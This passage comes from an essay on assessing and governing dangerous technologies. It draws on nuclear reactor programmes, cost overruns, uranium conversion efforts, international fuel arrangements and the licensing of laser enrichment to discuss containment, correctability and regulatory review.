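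In biology, the entry on the ease of making new pathogens needs the most attention. ORF Middle East's *From Satellites to Synthetic Biology* names four developments that have raised the risk of misuse: DNA synthesis, do-it-yourself laboratories, the combination of AI with biotechnology, and mirror biology, which aims to build living things from mirror images of natural molecules. Tucker discussed the first two in 2010, so AI and mirror biology are the newer concerns. Language models have helped novices far more on written tests than in the laboratory, so the entry should probably now read "easier to plan, still hard to do" and be dated.

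The information column has changed most, in opposite directions. In 2016 Harris could treat advanced cyber weapons as an exception because they were difficult to make. They still are, but Coruna showed that this difficulty offers little protection once a tool has leaked. In the other direction, some information technology now needs special materials or facilities, because the most advanced AI systems depend on scarce chips.

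An assessor should therefore no longer rate "information technology" as a single entry. Malicious software, AI chips and finished AI models need separate ratings because each has its own costs and points of control. Researchers have not settled how to do this. In *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) are still asking how designers and regulators can prevent the misuse of IT.

### Do technologies with many users have no stable equilibrium?

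Harris and Lin treat a large number of users as one obstacle among several. Kusnezov and Jones (2017) go further in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?* and suggest that having many users could put some technologies entirely beyond traditional regulation. If they were right, an assessor could skip most of the ratings and count the users.

Kusnezov and Jones's argument depends on the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. They see a successful treaty as the discovery of such an equilibrium, in which each party keeps to the agreement because it would lose by departing from it alone. They argue that technologies such as cyber weapons and gene editing have so many users that there may be no equilibrium for negotiators to find.

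To support this, they use a model in which a number of players, *p*, repeatedly choose between several actions. Each player keeps a score, *Q*, for every action. After each round, the player updates the score in this way:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + what the action would have earned on average in that round

Players forget past rounds at a rate α between 0 and 1. At 0 they give all past rounds equal weight, and at 1 they remember only the latest. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(β*Q), where β measures how strongly they favour actions with high scores. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they nearly always take the action with the highest score. Galla and Farmer (2011) explain in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* that experiments have found this kind of model a reasonable approximation of how people learn in games.

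Kusnezov and Jones take their main result from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016), which studies games with randomly generated payoffs. When the number of players, *p*, is large, behaviour settles down only if α/β is at least about √*p*. Otherwise the players keep reacting to one another, and their choices can vary chaotically. If α is 0.1, β must be below about 0.01 with 100 players and below about 0.001 with 10,000. The exact formula for unrelated payoffs, α/β = √(e(*p* − 1)), lowers these limits to about 0.006 and 0.0006.

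Within these limits, players barely respond to how well an action works. If one action always earns one unit more than another, roughly the usual spread of payoffs in this model, players in the long run choose it e^(β/α) times as often. That is only about 11% more often when β is 0.01, and about 1% more often when β is 0.001. Kusnezov and Jones reasonably assume that hackers respond much more strongly to success than this, so they place cyber weapons well inside the chaotic region.

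### What the model leaves out

Every game in this model has an equilibrium, whatever the values of α, β and *p*, so the conclusion that none exists is wrong. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random between actions with fixed probabilities. The games in this model are finite and allow mixed strategies. Sanders and colleagues write that complicated games typically have numerous equilibria, and that the difficulty is finding them.

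Rock, paper, scissors, for example, has an equilibrium in which both players choose each option a third of the time. But two players who always pick whatever would have beaten their opponent's last move will never reach it, and will cycle through the options indefinitely. Likewise, people in the model who learn in a certain way may not reach an equilibrium. Galla and Farmer caution that other ways of learning might succeed where one fails, although they suspect that some games are too complicated for any method based on past experience.

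This is a serious problem for Kusnezov and Jones, because governments can reach an equilibrium by negotiating a treaty rather than by trial and error. They can propose terms, work out who would gain from breaking them, and revise the terms accordingly.

The model also leaves out most of what a regulator does, because its payoffs are fixed and laws work by changing payoffs, for example through fines or prison sentences. Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 1, which is far inside the supposedly chaotic region, and that penalties make obeying the law worth one unit more than any attack, whatever others do. Players would end up obeying about 22,000 times as often as they chose any particular attack, whether there were 100 players or 10,000. In this case, players' attention to results makes behaviour more stable, contrary to what the condition implies.

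Kusnezov and Jones also have to assume that the players' interests mostly conflict. Sanders and colleagues find that when interests tend to coincide, players who learn in this way settle on one of several stable outcomes. Many internet users share interests, such as keeping the internet running, and an agreement could help them settle on a better outcome.

The evidence for very large groups is also mathematical. Sanders and colleagues could simulate at most five players, because the number of payoffs grows so quickly as players are added. For larger groups they relied on calculations that assume that players have an unlimited number of possible actions and that each player's payoffs depend on what every other player does. Most hackers, though, deal with only a few others.

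The model gives some support to the view that behaviour becomes harder to predict as the number of users grows, but regulators can often manage without predictability. Burglars change their methods all the time, and the police still try to keep burglaries down. Kusnezov and Jones themselves suggest that small, well-placed interventions might limit the instability.

A more practical obstacle is that penalties only deter people who expect to be caught. Google's researchers linked Coruna to several groups of users, so Robert Rosner's statement in the preface to the study by Harris and colleagues that tracing an attack to its source may be practically impossible in information technology now looks too pessimistic. But when a group operates from another country, putting its members on trial is much harder than identifying the group.

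## Judging whether the owners can correct or stop it

High cost and complexity keep newcomers out, but they can also make it hard for the owners to change a technology or give it up. After judging how well a technology can be contained, an assessor then asks whether its few owners could do either if it turned out badly.

### What makes a technology inflexible

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge responded to his own dilemma by arguing that people who cannot foresee a technology's harms should choose a technology they can correct, rather than try to improve their forecasts. A choice passes his test if the people who made it would discover a mistake quickly and could fix it quickly and cheaply.

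*The Management of Scale* (1992) describes the technologies that fail as those that come in large units, take a long time to build, need a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure. Project Ike has all four features. Large units give engineers few chances to learn because few are built, and a long lead time delays the first evidence of a mistake. Owners are reluctant to write off a large investment, and special infrastructure loses its value along with the technology it serves.

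Long lead times do the most damage when a buyer orders many units at once. Before the first unit runs, the buyer has committed to roughly the number it orders per year multiplied by the years needed to build one. In the late 1970s France was ordering five or six nuclear reactors a year, and those in its first series took an average of 63 months to build, according to Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009). At that rate, France committed to 26 to 32 reactors in the time it took to build one. Romanowicz, writing for the trade publication edie, notes that commissioning reactors in batches allowed a generic fault to spread on two occasions.

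### Evidence from cost overruns

A cost overrun is a mistake that somebody discovered after committing the money. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, has collected figures on more than 16,000 projects of 25 types, comparing the final cost, excluding inflation, with the estimate at approval. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes at length from his 2023 book on them. The average overrun was 238% for nuclear waste stores, 157% for the Olympic Games and 120% for nuclear power stations, but only 1% for solar power. Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* gives Flyvbjerg's figure for wind power as 13%.

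Some of these averages probably rest on few projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) uses data on 194 reactors but only 22 completed waste stores. The figure for reactors has better support. Hurley describes a Boston University study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, which found an average overrun of 102.5% for nuclear plants. The study also found that the risk was significantly higher for projects above 1,561 megawatts, about the size of one very large reactor.

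*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) attributes the pattern to learning. A company that builds the same module repeatedly can try a few, see what goes wrong and improve the next ones, whereas a one-off project has to work the first time. Repeated units also make it easier to change course. The owner of a wind farm can add or remove turbines as demand changes, but the Channel Tunnel has a fixed capacity, and demand has reached only a little over half of it. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) found that costs more than doubled for two in ten of the 245 large dams it studied. It calls such investments fragile because unexpected events easily turn them into losses, and the damage is typically irreversible.

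Information technology doesn't fit this explanation as well, since software has no large physical units. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared IT projects with 22 other project types and found that IT had the most extreme overruns. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that only about 41% of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear projects. But 18% of the IT projects exceeded their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun among those was 453%.

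The researchers describe these extreme cases with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects with an outcome worse than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. For IT they estimate α at 0.92, so an outcome twice as bad is about 53% as common (2^−0.92 ≈ 0.53). Each doubling in severity therefore contributes slightly more to the total than the one before. As a result, the average never settles as more projects are added, and it is useless for budgeting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest from their data that custom-built designs and hasty decisions drive this risk. If they are right, an assessor should ask both how big a system is and how much of it is custom-built.

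Overruns are an imperfect measure of how easily a project can be corrected, because they also depend on how honest the first estimate was. A project that finishes on budget may still be impossible to abandon later.

### The cost of France's 58 reactors

France had unusually good conditions for learning from its mistakes. A single state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors to a few standard designs under stable rules. Even so, Grubler estimated that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last.

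The planners noticed that costs were rising, but they responded by ordering larger reactors, which they expected to be cheaper per kilowatt. These turned out to be more complicated to build. The planners had also forecast in 1973 that France would need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it needed 430. When they finally cut back orders, they stretched out the remaining construction to keep skilled teams together, which Grubler thinks raised costs further.

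Grubler had to infer the cost of each generation of reactors from EDF's annual spending. In 2012 the French national audit office published the actual costs, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used them to check his work. His figures were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the later ones. Costs had risen by an average of 3.76% a year, not the 8.97% his estimates implied. In a 2015 summary, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated that costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 from the first reactor to the last, compared with about seven in the United States.

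They also found that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type, and that larger and safer reactors cost more. These effects are hard to separate because there were only 29 pairs of reactors to compare, and size, experience and construction time all rose together. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes the idea that people inherently get worse at building reactors as they build more of them, and the audited figures support that objection. France seems to have learned from repetition, then lost much of the benefit each time it changed the design.

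### Small units and large ones

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies ranging from light, cheap household devices to power stations. In the paper, a technology is "granular" if its units are small and cheap, and "lumpy" if they are large and expensive. The table shows how much of the variation in each characteristic is statistically accounted for by unit cost or size.

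| Characteristic | Variation accounted for | Pattern among smaller or cheaper units |
|---|---|---|
| Technical lifetime | 80% | Shorter lives |
| Number of component parts | 77% | Fewer parts |
| Fall in cost with each doubling of total capacity | 33% | Faster falls |
| Time taken to grow from 1% to 50% of the market | 22% | Faster growth |

The first two rows are the most relevant to correction. Owners of short-lived, simple equipment can soon replace it with something better and have less to redesign. Wilson and colleagues also examined overruns in 350 electricity projects. Bigger hydroelectric, nuclear and thermal plants tended to carry more financial risk, while bigger solar and wind farms tended to carry less because they consist of more copies of the same unit.

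These are simple correlations, and Wilson and colleagues warn that they leave out other influences, such as profitability. They also point to cars as an exception. Cars are fairly small and cheap, but they took decades to spread because roads and cities had to change around them. Changing a country's dependence on cars is also much harder than replacing a single car.

The same evidence suggests that small, cheap units are hard to contain, because they spread faster and reach more people. A technology that each owner can easily correct may therefore be very hard to keep from the wrong people, and may be impossible to recall. An assessor should judge separately whether an owner can correct one unit and whether anyone can correct all of them.

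### Accidents that outrun their operators

Some mistakes become disasters before anyone can correct them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. Their parts interact in complex ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that operators have no time to work out what is happening.

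Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

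He thought the two properties made contradictory demands on management. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow orders and drills without hesitation. Since he believed no organisation could do both, he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He was willing to tolerate other risky systems, such as air travel and chemical plants, and try to improve them.

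A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that did seem to manage both, which they called high-reliability organisations. On American aircraft carriers, for example, they found that officers normally gave orders by rank, but authority shifted to the people with the most relevant expertise when flying became intense. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own errors.

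Carrier crews have an advantage, though, because they can learn from small failures over thousands of landings. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied a system without that advantage, American control of nuclear weapons. He expected the high-reliability researchers to be right but found a history of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. In 1968, for instance, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the Thule radar station in Greenland. The bomber was monitoring the station so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. If it had hit the station, it could have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

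Clarke and Perrow add that organisations often write emergency plans based on very little experience, and then use the plans to convince themselves and others that the system is safe. They think this helps explain why such organisations fail to learn.

Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often. The Berkeley group showed that some organisations had excellent records but did not show that others could copy them. An assessor can still use both arguments by finding out how much time operators would have between the first warning and irreversible damage, and whether they can practise on failures that do little harm.

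### Lock-in and momentum

A technology that works well can also become hard to give up. The economist Brian Arthur explained how an early lead can produce lock-in. As more people adopt a technology, it gets cheaper to make, people get better at making and using it, and others come to expect it to last. Some technologies, such as telephones, also become more useful as more people join. A rival technology then has to overcome these advantages, so it may fail even if it is better.

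The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electricity networks, argued that society shapes a technology most while it is young, and that the technology shapes society more as it acquires factories, trained staff and people whose careers depend on it. He called this "technological momentum". One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF, which learned to run high-pressure reactions to make ammonia. After the First World War it had engineers and equipment free for other work, so it moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the firm's successor, IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

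Hughes did not think momentum was unstoppable. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg takes a similar view in his essay *Momentum*. He argues that even governments struggle to steer large systems once they exist, but that people could have built them differently. He therefore urges countries that are still modernising to think early about irreversible decisions.

A technology is easier to stop when something else can do its job, as nuclear power in Germany and France shows. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and they never restarted. Reactors had supplied a little over a fifth of Germany's electricity but about three quarters of France's, so a comparable order in France would have been far more disruptive. France experienced some of this disruption in 2022, when EDF had to take many reactors offline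 to look for cracks in their pipes or catch up on maintenance, and the country imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over four decades.

Both countries had large reactors with long lead times and heavy capital costs. They differed in how much of the economy relied on the reactors, which Collingridge's four features would not have revealed. Even so, Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for its decision, and it did not close its last reactors until 2023.

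### Does the technology decide who is in charge?

A society might struggle to correct a technology that only a powerful central authority can run. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) distinguishes the strong claim that a technology requires a particular kind of authority from the weaker claim that it is merely more compatible with some political arrangements than with others. His clearest case of the strong claim is the atomic bomb, which is so dangerous that any country possessing it needs a strict chain of command. As an example of the weaker claim, he thinks solar power suits a decentralised society better than nuclear power does, although nobody has to organise it that way.

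France and the United States both built nuclear reactors and remained democracies. Their record doesn't support the suggestion made in the 1970s by Denis Hayes, an environmentalist who opposed nuclear power, that only a totalitarian state might be able to rely on reactors safely. The two countries also organised ownership differently, although France modelled the earliest of its 58 reactors on an American plant and built them under licence from the American company Westinghouse. One state utility owned all the French reactors, while in the United States many separate companies ordered reactors, often with customised designs. Reactors need guards, inspectors and trained operators, but institutions chose who would own them and how many to build.

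### Who can overrule the owners?

If only a government or a few firms can afford a technology, there may be nobody else with the knowledge and power to correct them. Collingridge thought that mistakes come to light when people with competing interests look for them. Outsiders will struggle to find mistakes if they cannot see the accounts or build an alternative.

In France, a commission of government and industry bodies planned the nuclear programme. Protests grew in the mid-1970s but died down, partly because it became clear that they would not change the policy. The full costs became public only in 2000, after the last reactor was in operation, and the country created its independent nuclear safety authority in 2006. Grubler credits this centralised system with the programme's speed, but it also let the planners keep ordering reactors that the country did not need.

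The French system did correct one large mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to keep building reactors of its own design, while EDF preferred the American type. EDF won in 1970, partly because de Gaulle's anti-American policies were fading, and France switched to the American type. EDF could challenge the Commission because it had its own engineers and political influence, which the protesters lacked.

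The Suffolk County government stopped the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island by refusing to take part in an evacuation plan, because it did not believe that people could get away in time. The owner had already finished the plant, at a cost of roughly $6 billion, when it agreed in 1989 to close it before it entered commercial service. Local customers paid for much of the cost through their electricity bills for years afterwards. Stopping the plant would have cost far less if the county's objection had been decisive before construction.

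Governments are not always independent enough to play this role. Wilson and colleagues observe that the high initial cost of lumpy technologies and the serious consequences of failure encourage governments to guarantee returns or share the risks. A government that has done so loses money if it orders a halt. But an order is easier to carry out when there are few owners. Germany had to deal with only four companies, whereas nobody could have sent a similar order to every holder of Coruna.

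### Questions for an assessor

Correcting a technology takes time to notice the error, decide to act and carry out the decision. The time spent deciding is easy to overlook. Japan's experimental Monju reactor caught fire in 1995, shortly after its completion, so the trouble was obvious at once. According to the extracts that Friedemann reproduces, the government did not decide to close it permanently until 2016, after spending $12 billion. It expected dismantling to take another 30 years and cost $3.4 billion.

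An assessor can put the following questions to the owners, and then check the answers with someone who does not depend on them.

| Question | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long would it take to detect an error? | Construction time, plus the time before harm appears | Owners will have ordered many more units by then |
| How long would it take to reverse, and at what cost? | Time to decide and to act, and the cost of compensation, dismantling and replacement | Owners have no estimate, or no money set aside |
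| Who can order a stop? | A named body with legal power, its own information and no financial stake | Only the owners know the costs and risks |
| What would fail if it stopped? | The share of an essential service that depends on it, and how soon something else could take over | No substitute would be ready in time |

An assessor has to ask what the owners must keep running after they stop the technology, and for how long. At Fukushima, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel still needed cooling. All three melted down after the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling pumps.

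The answers should appear alongside the containment rating, not be averaged with it, because a nuclear programme could do well on containment and badly on all four questions.

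## Choosing changes that would make it manageable

When a technology scores badly on containment or correction, its owners and suppliers can sometimes make it easier to contain or correct by changing what it runs on, who operates it or how big each unit is. For each weakness, an assessor should ask what someone could change and check whether the change would create a new weakness elsewhere.

### Replacing the dangerous material

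Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. Many have run on highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains at least 20% uranium-235 and, at its most enriched, is suitable for bombs. Since 1978 the United States has been helping operators switch to low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20%. A converted reactor can do much the same work, but its fuel is far harder to turn into a weapon.

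According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), the American list of reactors to convert or close grew from 129 to 200 between 2009 and 2014. At the time of the report, 112 of them still had to be converted or closed, with a deadline of 2035. The National Academies prefer getting rid of highly enriched uranium to guarding it, because guards can fail and a country has to keep paying for them.

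The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, runs the programme. NNSA has since counted its 111th conversion or closure, at Kyoto University in Japan. If the list has not changed, about 90 reactors remain. The programme has been completing roughly two a year and would need about ten a year to meet its deadline.

The programme has probably dealt with the easier reactors already. According to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, many of the others have unique designs and demanding requirements that no approved LEU fuel can meet. The programme planned to have a denser fuel ready by 2022, but in 2024 NNSA was still planning four more years of tests. In June 2026 American officials met to discuss the work left to convert reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and a federal standards laboratory, as the notice for the Nuclear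 Regulatory Commission's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026) shows. Conversion can take a long time even when the owner is willing. NNSA dates the start of the Kyoto project, for example, to the late 2000s.

Russia has been less willing to convert its reactors. It had 32 research reactors and similar facilities running on HEU in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). It had already ended its conversion agreement with the United States, blaming American hostility, as Physics World's *US unfazed by Russia ending reactor co-operation* reports.

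The total also includes reactors that closed without converting. An earlier count in the American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* had 71 conversions and 31 closures. A closed reactor no longer needs HEU, but the HEU can remain on site for decades. Venezuela's only research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, and its last 13.5 kg of uranium remained there until 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

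A better measure of success is how many countries have none of the material left. By 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had none, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Final Stretch* (2020). No thief can steal HEU from those places, and their governments would have to enrich or import uranium before they could misuse it. Substitution works well when the replacement does nearly the same job and somebody else pays for the switch, but it is much less effective when the owner values the original material for its own sake.

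### Supplying the fuel but not the plant

Most countries with reactors will buy their fuel as long as they trust their suppliers, but Argentina's response to the American cutoff suggests this trust is easily lost.

To strengthen it, the IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which received its first uranium in 2019. Donors provided about $150 million. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes of LEU, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country that has accepted IAEA safeguards and is complying with them can buy from the bank if a political dispute or other exceptional event interrupts its normal supply.

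The bank is too small to protect a country with many reactors from a long embargo. It also stores uranium as a chemical compound that a manufacturer must still turn into fuel for a particular type of reactor, so a customer could have the uranium and still lack usable fuel. More importantly, the guarantee excludes any country in breach of its safeguards, the kind of country that worries other governments most.

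Iran has long cited Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, to argue that foreign promises are worthless. In the 1970s it lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired an indirect share of about 10%. After the 1979 revolution the French and Iranian governments disputed the contract, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. The episode gave Iran a respectable reason for enriching its own uranium. A fuel guarantee might not have changed its plans, though, because fuel alone will not satisfy a government that wants the option of a bomb.

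Urenco is a more successful example of shared ownership. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their governments still have to approve any transfer of the technology. The partnership let West Germany enrich uranium in view of two neighbours that would have been nervous about a purely German programme.

Urenco's partners also sell the use of centrifuges without revealing how to make them. In the nuclear chapter of the study by Harris and colleagues, James Acton describes how plants in the United States and France use Urenco's designs on "black box" terms, which let the operators run the machines without learning the classified details. Project Ike's centrifuges will come from the same family of designs.

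Sealing equipment hides its design from customers, but the maker's own staff can still steal it. Khan got his plans while working for a Dutch subcontractor, and Acton notes that Brazil and India may also be using stolen Urenco technology. Because three countries and their suppliers shared the secret, there were more places to steal it from.

A host that expelled the foreign engineers could also keep running the plant for as long as the sealed machines lasted, and might try to use it for weapons. This has mattered little so far because the hosts have been the United States, France and China, which already have nuclear weapons. Russia made an exception to its own policy when it sold centrifuges to China. Nobody has tried the arrangement in a country whose neighbours seriously doubt its intentions.

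### International ownership

In 1946 the US government considered a much more ambitious scheme. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, had asked advisers to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity, including enrichment. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence.

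The advisers had concluded that a ban that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods" offered no hope of security. Where countries are allowed to own enrichment plants, an inspector who finds one has to work out what it is for. Under the plan, no country would have had a legitimate reason to own one, so finding one would have been a warning in itself. International ownership would therefore have largely avoided the problem that Vaynman and Volpe later called low distinguishability.

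A government could still have seized the authority's plants on its own territory, so the advisers wanted to spread the plants among countries. Other countries would then have plants too, and time to respond. Acton calls the report extraordinarily prescient but finds a gap in its reasoning. The advisers rejected inspections because they could not physically prevent a country from making a bomb, and overlooked the possibility that the risk of discovery might deter a country from trying. He finds this odd because their own plan relied on deterrence for its enforcement.

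The plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test it. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American version to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the new controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. In late December, only days after Soviet scientists had started their first reactor, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

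Better drafting probably would not have saved it. Stalin had little reason to accept a system that left the United States as the only country with the bomb, and many Americans did not want to give up their lead. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he imagined it would at least receive and distribute nuclear material donated by the countries with weapons. As Acton notes, it never took on that task and became mainly an inspectorate. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a very small version of what Eisenhower had in mind.

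International ownership would be easier to arrange before any country has a lead to protect. But governments are unlikely to hand over a promising technology before they can see how dangerous it is, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. A more realistic approach is to put one sensitive step under joint control, as Urenco's founders did, and to start with countries that already trust one another.

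### Reviewing a technology before the money is spent

Before a company builds a plant, a government can also ask whether the plant's success would make the world more dangerous. The United States has twice had the chance to do this with SILEX, a method invented by the Australian company Silex Systems for enriching uranium with lasers.

Attempts to enrich uranium with lasers had disappointed people for decades. The American government's laser programme lasted 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before its managers abandoned it in 1999. General Electric bought the rights to SILEX in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a licence in 2009. According to Acton, the company boasted that a laser plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Those advantages could also make a secret plant harder to find.

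Acton lists several questions that a review should have asked:

- Would a profitable laser plant inspire other countries to develop their own?
- Could the company keep the process secret for decades?
- How well would IAEA safeguards work at such a plant?
- If the United States refused a licence, would Silex Systems take the technology elsewhere?

He complains that the government "did not even try" to find the answers, though he does not think they would obviously have counted against SILEX. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered proliferation mostly the business of other departments, and those departments ignored it. Only the company itself tried to analyse the risk with detailed knowledge of the process. Its unpublished assessment was reportedly seven pages long, three of which contained the authors' biographies. The Commission granted the licence in September 2012.

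The American Physical Society had meanwhile petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment with every application for an enrichment or reprocessing plant. It said that the relevant facts were scattered through each application and that nobody put them together. The Commission refused in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013). It argued mainly that a company could not produce a useful assessment without access to secret intelligence. It added that its rules already protect classified designs and nuclear material, and that the State Department had assessed SILEX in 1999, when Australia agreed to transfer the technology.

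The Commission is right that a company is badly placed to judge what foreign governments might do, so someone else should write the assessment. The 1999 assessment is a partial answer to Acton. Assessments of that kind mainly cover whether a treaty's safeguards are adequate and whether the recipient would use the technology for military purposes. They are not designed to show whether commercial success in the recipient country would encourage imitators, and in 1999 nobody knew whether SILEX would work commercially.

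General Electric and Hitachi never built their plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, their venture, Global Laser Enrichment, gave up its licence in January 2021 as ownership of the venture passed to Silex Systems and the Canadian uranium company Cameco. In 2025 it finished large-scale tests of the process and applied for another licence, this time to build at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would mainly reprocess material left over from an old diffusion plant next door. It could also enrich natural uranium up to 8%.

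The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *GLE Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility, McCracken County, Kentucky Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) lists nonproliferation and the application of IAEA safeguards as outside its scope. It gives the plant's planned annual capacity as 6 million separative work units, a measure of enrichment effort. A large reactor needs about 100,000 units a year, so the plant could supply about 60 reactors. WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment's Paducah site* (2026) mentions studies that found laser methods need less space and power than centrifuges, so Acton's worry about secret plants still applies.

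The Commission issued the new licence on 30 November 2026, two months ahead of schedule. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion and the start of production at 2030. The company has not yet made its final investment decision, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*, so the government could carry out a proper review before the company spends most of the money. By the mid-2030s, when the plant is due to reach full capacity, power companies may depend on it.

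A review is useful only if it could change the decision. According to Acton, a country with a sensitive technology can develop it and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions, or hold back and encourage others to do the same. The United States has mostly held back from reprocessing since 1976, when President Ford suspended it. France, Japan, Russia and Britain continued, but most countries with reactors have never reprocessed their fuel. American restraint may have helped, but uranium also turned out to be more plentiful than expected, which made plutonium fuel uneconomic, and holding back is easiest when a technology has little economic value.

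### Making units smaller

Mistakes cost less when units are smaller and standardized, as the record of solar and wind farms suggests. Several companies hope to bring this advantage to nuclear power with small modular reactors, which factories would make in series. An owner could add reactors one at a time and stop if demand fell.

The benefit depends on how quickly buyers order the reactors. Suppose a factory delivers 20 reactors a year and each takes three years from order to operation. If orders arrive at the same rate, buyers will have committed to 60 before the first one runs, about twice as many as France did with its large reactors. Each reactor would put less money at risk, but a design fault could require repairs at 60 sites. Buyers can avoid this by running a few reactors for some years before ordering more. Manufacturers will probably resist, because a factory needs steady orders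 to keep its prices down.

Licences can help too. The Paducah licence lasts for up to 40 years. A regulator could instead approve a new technology in stages and require evidence from each stage before allowing the next. Staged approval would make the project riskier for investors, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be very hard to undo.

A more awkward problem is that small reactors are also easier to spread. A country with a weak electricity grid and a modest budget cannot use a large reactor but might buy a small one. This is one of their main attractions, but it would also give inspectors more sites to visit in more countries. Whether this spread increases the risk of nuclear weapons depends largely on the fuel.

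### The dispute over fuel for small reactors

Today's power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%. Many new designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains about 10 to 20% uranium-235. The higher concentration lets engineers make a reactor smaller or run it longer between refuellings. Most designers want 19.75%, just below the legal threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU).

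Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Science* that this threshold is unsafe for the quantities that power reactors need. Kemp also studied centrifuges, and his co-authors include Richard Garwin, a veteran American weapons designer. They believe a single reactor could contain enough HALEU for a weapon. If they are right, a country with such reactors might be days from a bomb, and other governments would have almost no time to react.

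Much of their case is historical. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% could be in large enough amounts. It therefore allowed exports of fuel enriched up to 20% only in small amounts. Later American security rules exempted any quantity below 20%. The reasons remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger because only research reactors used HALEU, and each held too little to matter. The rules no longer limited quantity when companies began planning reactors that would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

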